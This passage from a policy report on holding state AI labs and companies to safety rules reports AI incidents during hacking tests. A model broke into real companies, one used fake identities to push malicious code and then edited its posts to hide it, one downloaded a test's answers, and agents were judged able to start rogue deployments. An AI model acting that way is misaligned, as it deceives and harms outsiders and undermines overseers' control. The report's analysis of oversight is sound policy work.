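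The companies met the deadline. The Department of Energy (2026) announced the fourth criticality by July 4, though that one was a test at essentially zero power. A Texas reactor built by Oklo followed in August, less than a year after construction began, and the department cleared it for unrestricted operation in November, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). A few months without an accident is very little evidence that the shorter rules are safe.

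The reactors also show how a private company can come under a state's lighter rules. The companies got the department's approval process but not its money, and an official told them that the programme was "not a funding opportunity". If an AI law exempted state programmes, the exemption could likewise extend to private companies, and a company might seek a government contract partly to get it.

Meanwhile, outside checks weakened. The safety board is supposed to have five members but had only one by August 2026, too few to issue formal recommendations, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026), a post on an anti-nuclear website. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), which is better sourced, reports that the board's chair told Congress the department had refused to give the board unredacted reports,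 schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases. Congress had strengthened the board's legal right of access only a few years earlier, after a similar dispute. In September, a bipartisan committee of New Mexico's legislature unanimously complained to the energy secretary about both the rules and the obstruction of the board.

The department's internal checks shrank too. GAO, Congress's auditor, describes the nuclear weapons agency in *National Nuclear Security Administration* as having its largest workload since the Cold War. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that the auditors found the agency had lost more staff than it had recently gained and had cut back its oversight of how well sites protect nuclear material.

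### Anthrax at the disease control agency

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs some of the country's most secure laboratories and helps regulate those run by others. In June 2014, one of its high-security laboratories treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them, checked a sample for growth after 24 hours, saw none and sent the material to laboratories with weaker protection. About a week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on plates from the same batch. Dozens of staff might have breathed in live anthrax. Many took antibiotics, and nobody fell ill.

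In its own report that July, the CDC blamed the lack of a written plan approved by senior scientists and disclosed a second accident. Its influenza laboratory had sent a mild bird flu virus to an Agriculture Department laboratory without realizing that a deadly strain had contaminated it. Scientists there discovered the mistake and told their CDC colleagues in May, but the CDC's leaders didn't hear of it for about six weeks.

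The CDC and the Agriculture Department share the job of regulating dangerous pathogens, and since 2012 the Agriculture Department had led the inspections of the CDC's laboratories so that the CDC wouldn't be judging itself. This arrangement didn't prevent either accident, but it led to a blunt account afterwards, which reported that anthrax had been stored in a refrigerator in an unrestricted corridor. The CDC closed two laboratories and halted shipments from its high-security ones, the head of the anthrax laboratory resigned, and Congress held hearings.

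GAO reviewed the arrangement in 2017 and found that the inspectors still weren't fully independent, because both halves of the programme belonged to agencies that run their own laboratories. The two agencies also have some reason to be lenient with each other. But the exchange probably did more good than inspection by the CDC's own staff would have. It worked partly because the CDC isn't secret, so hearings and press coverage made it much harder for its leaders to ignore the inspectors.

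### Why fines do little

A fine changes a company's behaviour because its owners lose money. Suppose a ministry's AI lab has to pay $10 million for skipping its tests. If the fine goes to the treasury and the ministry replaces the money, the government has paid itself. If the ministry doesn't replace it, the lab has to cut something, perhaps its safety team. The official who set the deadline loses nothing personally in either case. Konisky and Teodoro point out that a fine on a public agency also punishes the public that the regulator is meant to protect.

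Regulators can hardly threaten public bodies with closure either. No environmental regulator could put the US Navy out of business, for example. A public lab may also have no customers or competitors. Complying is harder for public agencies because they have to persuade politicians or taxpayers to pay for new equipment, while companies can often raise prices. This is partly why Konisky, quoted in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), suggests helping public bodies comply and warns against assuming that privatization is the answer.

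Fines work better where a contractor runs the lab. In February 2014 a drum of nuclear waste burst at an underground storage site in New Mexico because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The site closed for almost three years. The Energy Department cut the Los Alamos contractor's yearly fee by about 90%, to $6 million, and the contractor's owners bore the loss. A similar penalty would work for an AI lab that a company or university runs for the state, provided the department in charge is willing to admit that its own project went wrong.

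### What governments use instead

A court can't normally fine a national government unless the government has agreed to it, a protection called sovereign immunity. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states couldn't fine the Energy Department for past breaches of hazardous waste and water law. Within months, Congress waived immunity for hazardous waste, so when New Mexico sought $54 million over the burst drum and related failings, the department had to negotiate. It agreed to pay for about $73 million of roads, water systems and other projects in the state. The money still came from taxpayers, but an outside authority had held the department accountable, and the settlement was expensive and public enough for the department's leaders to notice.

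Separate inspectors are the most common substitute. They work best when the agency they inspect can't choose them, limit their staff or deny them access. The nuclear safety board has good technical people and the right clearances, but the department can ignore it with almost no consequences. A stronger design would make permission to operate expire unless an inspector renewed it, so an agency that turned the inspector away would have to stop its project.

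A legislature can also demand reports, then use hearings and budgets to press for changes. In November 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would make the Energy Department announce its decisions on new nuclear facilities and changes to safety rules within three days. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills* adds that the department would have to send Congress a yearly account of everything it authorized. The bill would make it much harder to repeat the secret rewriting of 2025. However, it exempts classified and commercially sensitive material, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Finds Its Fast Lane for Nuclear Legislation* (2026) rightly distinguishes learning of a decision from seeing the analysis behind it.

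Finally, a regulator can intervene when the technology leaves government control. Patel (2026), in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, describes an October 2026 rule that lets companies use results from the government's test reactors when they apply for a commercial licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still judges safety for itself, and applicants must explain how their reactor differs from the one the government tested. An AI regulator could likewise use a national laboratory's test data but judge a model's safety for itself before the laboratory published the model or a company sold it.

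### A secret AI programme

Some of these substitutes would work even if a defence ministry were training a model for cyber operations and wouldn't admit that the model existed.

| Substitute | Open state lab | Secret programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine on the lab | weak | weak |
| Cutting a contractor's fee | useful | useful, if somebody outside the project judges the work |
| Inspection by a separate agency | yes | yes, with clearances and a right of entry |
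| Reports to the legislature | yes | to a few cleared members |
| Publishing decisions within days | yes | no |
| Waiver of immunity | yes | hardly |
| Review before public release | yes | only if the model is ever released |

Inspectors with security clearances are the most promising way to hold state labs to safety rules. The Energy Department's laboratories have people who understand both AI and weapons and already hold clearances, so they could inspect a Pentagon project. They shouldn't inspect the Energy Department's own models, and somebody from another department would be better for that. The inspectors would need to see raw test results, run their own tests and have a way to stop the work, because they couldn't appeal to the public if the department they were inspecting ignored them.

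Legislative reporting would still be possible, but weaker. American law already requires the executive to inform certain committees about secret programmes, but lets it tell only a handful of members about the most sensitive ones. Those members usually can't bring technical staff or discuss what they heard, and few of them could tell a good test of a model from a poor one. An inspector who reported to them without going through the ministry would make the briefings more useful.

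Waiving state labs' legal immunity would achieve little, because citizens can't sue over a training run they have never heard of. If they did hear of it, the government could ask the court to keep the evidence secret. State labs can't publish details of a secret programme, but a government could perhaps release a yearly count of serious incidents across all its secret AI work.

State labs could also follow the navy's reactor program and give their safety chief a long fixed term. An official who will still be responsible in eight years has less reason to rush out a model to meet this year's deadline. The measure would cost little and would not require the labs to disclose anything.

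### What agreements between states would add

All these measures depend on a government that wants to restrain itself, or a legislature or court that can force it to. Another state could be an outside check, because it shares neither the lab's budget nor its superiors.

A state's promise alone isn't enough to ensure that its labs follow safety rules. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly kept developing such weapons after joining it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president didn't admit the truth until 1992.

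Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would check that countries regulate their frontier developers properly, and countries that didn't comply couldn't import the most advanced chips. Chips suit this purpose because few companies make them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled good used in nuclear programmes.

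The nuclear model has a large gap, though, because its treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and doesn't require them to open their military sites to the agency. Under a similar treaty for AI, inspectors might check Apertus but not the most dangerous secret programmes. Arms control between rivals offers a better precedent. Under the New START treaty, which lasted from 2011 to 2026, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases, although the visits stopped in 2020. Each let the other into very secret places because it got the same access in return.

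Inspectors might be able to detect an undeclared training run without seeing the model. Belfield describes a proposal to send a mathematical challenge to random chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with such a run, and the inspector learns nothing about what it was computing. If 5% of the chips were secretly in use, challenging 60 at random would catch at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). This assumes that inspectors know about the data centre and that nobody has tampered with the chips.

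Such checks could reveal that a state is training a large model, but not whether it is doing so safely. To check safety, states would have to agree on tests and share some of the results. They might do this for biological weapons long before they did it for hacking, because militaries want to keep their hacking tools secret. The checks would also miss more models as a given ability took less computation to reach, and Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if training methods improved greatly.

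The threat to withhold chips would most influence a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which imports them. It would have less influence on China, which makes some of its own, and almost none on the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones. The United States or China would let a rival's inspectors into its programme only if the rival opened its own in exchange.

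## Whether large incumbents take more safety measures in practice

Outsiders can learn more about safety practices at companies than at state labs, because many companies publish their policies and test results. Judging by those documents, the largest American companies take the most precautions. But they also have the most staff to write documents, and several of them weakened their main safety promises in 2026.

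### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The institute collected public documents, benchmark results and companies' answers to a voluntary survey, up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade nine companies in six areas, with 37 indicators that they could weight as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

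| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | D |
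| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | D- |

The sixth area was existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. The best grade there was a D+, and six of the nine companies failed.

Large American companies took the top four places, but the fifth, xAI, failed overall. xAI, which SpaceX owns, scored two points lower than Anthropic even though it can afford almost any safeguard that Anthropic can. The average American company scored only about 1.1 points higher than the average company from elsewhere.

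The incumbents' lead was much larger for what companies disclose than for how their models behave. The top three were nearly two points ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba in information sharing, but only half a point ahead in current harms, which includes how models behave on safety benchmarks. Both Chinese companies beat Meta in current harms.

Good safety documents don't guarantee good practice, even at the highest-ranked companies. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonably good on paper, but the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement. A small firm may have good practice without good documents if everyone there reads the test results but nobody writes a policy about them.

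The grades also reflect the graders' views. A company whose leaders think catastrophe is unlikely will lose marks for existential safety whatever else it does. Z.ai's grade is out of date, since the evidence stops before the company delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August and helped write a framework for open releases in November. The index doesn't cover Moonshot, Amazon, any startup without revenue or any state lab, so it can't show how two of the four kinds of developer behave.

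### What companies promise and what they test

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers nine elements of developers' safety frameworks, such as capability thresholds and a schedule for testing, and includes some smaller developers. In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all nine, and Amazon had eight. The startup Magic had seven, while xAI had six and Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, had five. Naver, a large South Korean internet company, also had five, and the Canadian developer Cohere had four.

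This count somewhat overstates Magic's efforts, because Magic promises in its policy to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models, which is easier than running them. Still, a small firm can clearly afford to write a serious policy, and a large firm may not write one even though it has more money.

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the study's criteria for evaluations that match the particular risks of open weights, and most met none.

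That is a poor record, but it doesn't show that open-weight developers are more careless than closed ones. Paskov and colleagues didn't grade closed models, which don't need all the same tests. Some of the 37 families may also have been too weak to justify much testing. The review could count only the tests that developers described.

Resources probably explain part of the result. When OpenAI simulated an attacker misusing its open model gpt-oss, it used its own training system, which it calls "field-leading". Few small developers could simulate an attacker as capable. OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticize its method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, and METR judged that the company had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. Thinking Machines, a much younger company, also brought in outside testers before it published Inkling, so incumbents aren't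 the only developers that seek outside scrutiny.

### Weakened promises

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but the company removed that language in February 2026.

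*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, compares the two versions. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but promised less for the future. For example, it now recommends that the whole industry protect weights from foreign governments, but no longer commits to doing so regardless of its competitors. It also dropped an intermediate threshold for AI that can do the work of a junior researcher. In return, it promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally.

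Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends the change by arguing that a developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They point out that the old promise was less firm than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor raced ahead without equivalent ones.

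Their view is reasonable, but it means that a regulator couldn't have relied on the most prominent voluntary promise in the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index reviewers' finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Together with Anthropic, these are the four companies with the best grades. Mistral and DeepSeek have no similar retreat on record, partly because they hadn't published a safety framework that they could weaken.

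### Accidents during testing

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, or tried to, during tests of the models' hacking skills.

| Model | Who ran the test | What the model did | How it became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | UK AISI | tried to plant malicious code in a real software project | UK AISI noticed odd network traffic and published a report |
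| Other tests of Anthropic's models | Irregular, a contractor | broke into three companies | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar case |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | altered another company's internal systems | Meta announced it without naming the model |
| Google's Gemini | Irregular | broke into protected systems three times, then stopped | Google confirmed it after a newspaper asked |
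| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Frontier Security, an American startup | downloaded a test's answers | the testers announced it |

The Mythos 5 case is the most serious and the best documented. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent used several invented identities to press a volunteer to accept its malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

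Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but that rate isn't reliable. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online. The institute had also allowed internet access, switched off Anthropic's filters and, in some runs, wrongly told the agents that no legitimate solution existed. In October, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real and unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, though newer Claude models attacked less.

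Anthropic had the best grade in the index, yet its model behaved worst in this test. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the index counts the protections a company puts around its model, and the testers had removed some of them. Less capable models may also have stayed within the exercise because they couldn't do anything else. The incident shows that a rich company with a large safety staff can build a model that deceives strangers to finish a task, but it doesn't show that smaller companies build better-behaved models.

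Anthropic, Meta and Google can be compared more fairly on their similar accidents with the same contractor, Irregular. Anthropic didn't notice its three break-ins until it checked old records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It then told the affected companies on a Monday and the public that Thursday. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Meta left out the model's name, which the news site The Information supplied. Google knew about its incidents in July but said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked, according to a press report quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog. Google didn't think they warranted disclosure. In each incident, though, Gemini stopped once it had identified the systems as belonging to a real company.

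All three are incumbents, so size can't explain why they handled similar accidents so differently. The accidents also show that a contractor testing models for several companies can repeat the same mistake with each client. The Next Web's *Meta's AI model hacked a real company during a safety test* (2026) reports that Irregular called Meta's case the exact same problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A public testing service for startups could have the same weakness.

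Kimi K3's case was much milder than the early coverage suggested, and milder than those of the American models, which attacked real organizations. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) described a model that had broken out of a British government test environment. But Frontier Security had run the test, using free software from UK AISI, and its settings let the model reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Ticong's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026), Kimi found the test's files there and searched them for the answers. UK AISI called Frontier Security's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible".

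Frontier Security's chief executive concluded that Kimi lacked guardrails. This incident is weak evidence for that, but he may well be right, since government testers had also found that Kimi helped with attacks without resistance. Moonshot couldn't change the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded. In October the company said it had reduced the hacking ability of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

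Moonshot launched K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot could have used those eleven days to respond to outside tests, but it published a model that refused few requests.

Developers can't be ranked simply by counting their incidents, because a company that never tests a model's hacking skills won't have an accident during such a test, and one that doesn't check its old records won't find any past accidents in them.

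### Strong models inside the company

A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. Developers run their newest models internally, often with more access to sensitive systems than any customer would get. Tests shortly before release come too late to prevent harm from this internal use. For now the problem mainly concerns incumbents, since they have the strongest models and the most computers for those models to misuse.

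METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR's researchers use its most capable internal model, read the model's unedited reasoning and see private information about how staff used and monitored it. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it hard to shut down. It expected this to change considerably within months.

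The four companies deserve credit for taking part, and they could not veto the report. But any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor central, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. In a separate exercise, METR says, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A company with less monitoring might have had worse weaknesses, but nobody has published a comparable test of a startup or a state lab.

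The other hazard is that a model may speed up the building of its successor. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each model, and a flawed model could influence the training or testing of the next. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research reached if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. For example, if training computation and better methods each normally triple effective computation in a year, together they multiply it by nine. Doubling the rate of progress would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

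Both hazards justify extra duties for anyone who has such models. A law could require regular outside assessments of internal use, whether or not a release is planned, and prevent companies from quietly withdrawing from them. The external auditors that six companies promised to hire under the September accord could do some of these assessments. The law could also require companies to log what their agents do and limit what insiders can do with unrestricted models. Anthropic recommends that companies across the industry apply such limits to their chief executives too.

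Small developers would have little to do under these rules. Anthropic's policy says that third parties deciding who must make a safety case should try to spare small developers unnecessary work. Even so, the duties should depend on whether a developer uses very strong models for its own research, since a revenue test would miss a state lab that uses them this way.

### A wait before building the next model

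In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. The proposal is consistent with Anthropic's argument that stopping alone would be too damaging for any company, because a law would stop all the companies it covered. Williams and Freund had written months earlier that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

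The wait delays the next model most when the new model speeds up research most, which is when outsiders most need time to examine it. If the new model lets researchers work *s* times as fast as they did with the old one, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by about *w(1 − 1/s)* days, because work continues at the old speed in the meantime. A 75-day wait delays the next model by about a week if the new model speeds up research by 10%, 38 days if it doubles the speed, and 60 days if it makes research five times as fast.

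A better objection than regulatory capture is that foreign rivals wouldn't have to wait. If a company builds two generations of models a year and each new model doubles its research speed, waiting would set it back about 75 days a year. A six-month lead would disappear in roughly two and a half years, unless the rivals depend on copying the leader and slow down too. People who think China's laboratories would be less careful at the frontier have good reason to worry about this, though those who mainly fear the speed of progress may think the loss worthwhile.

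The rule would also be hard to write. A company could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps, none of which made them "much stronger". If the company could sell a model during the wait, customers who build AI themselves could use it for their research while its developer couldn't. Inspectors would also need to see how staff use the model every day, presumably one reason Amodei also wants evaluators inside the laboratories.

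A ninety-day wait may also be too short. METR's assessment window alone lasted four weeks, and METR then had to write private reports and agree with each company on what it could disclose. The wait might allow one thorough assessment, but it would leave little time to fix a serious problem.

### What predicts a developer's safety practice

The index scores can help test whether a company's size, country or release method best predicts its safety practices. The table divides the nine companies in each of these three ways, with Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral as the smaller companies and Meta among those that publish weights.

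| Division | Average score of first group | Average score of second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six large companies, three smaller ones | 1.63 | 0.56 |
| Five American companies, four others | 1.78 | 0.64 |
| Four mostly closed developers, five that publish weights | 1.90 | 0.77 |

The gap is about 1.1 points in each comparison because the groups largely overlap. Every American company in the index is large, and most of the smaller or foreign ones publish their weights. Nine scores are too few to separate the effects of size, country and open weights. The effect of capability is also hard to isolate, since the three companies with the best grades make the strongest models. They may take more precautions because their models are more dangerous, or because they have more money.

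A company's home country alone does not explain the grades well. The panel gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe. Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has the most demanding AI law, although some of the law's deadlines had not yet passed when the panel graded it.

Leadership probably explains much of the remaining differences between companies. The panel criticized Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI and found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Practice can also change faster than a company's size or nationality. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the panel's ranking and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. However, nobody has measured leadership separately, and the panel's changing judgment may account for some of these shifts.

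A developer's type is therefore a fair guide to how much it tests and publishes, but not to how far it should be trusted. Scores for large, American, mostly closed companies run from 0.65 to 2.66, which is most of the range for all nine companies.
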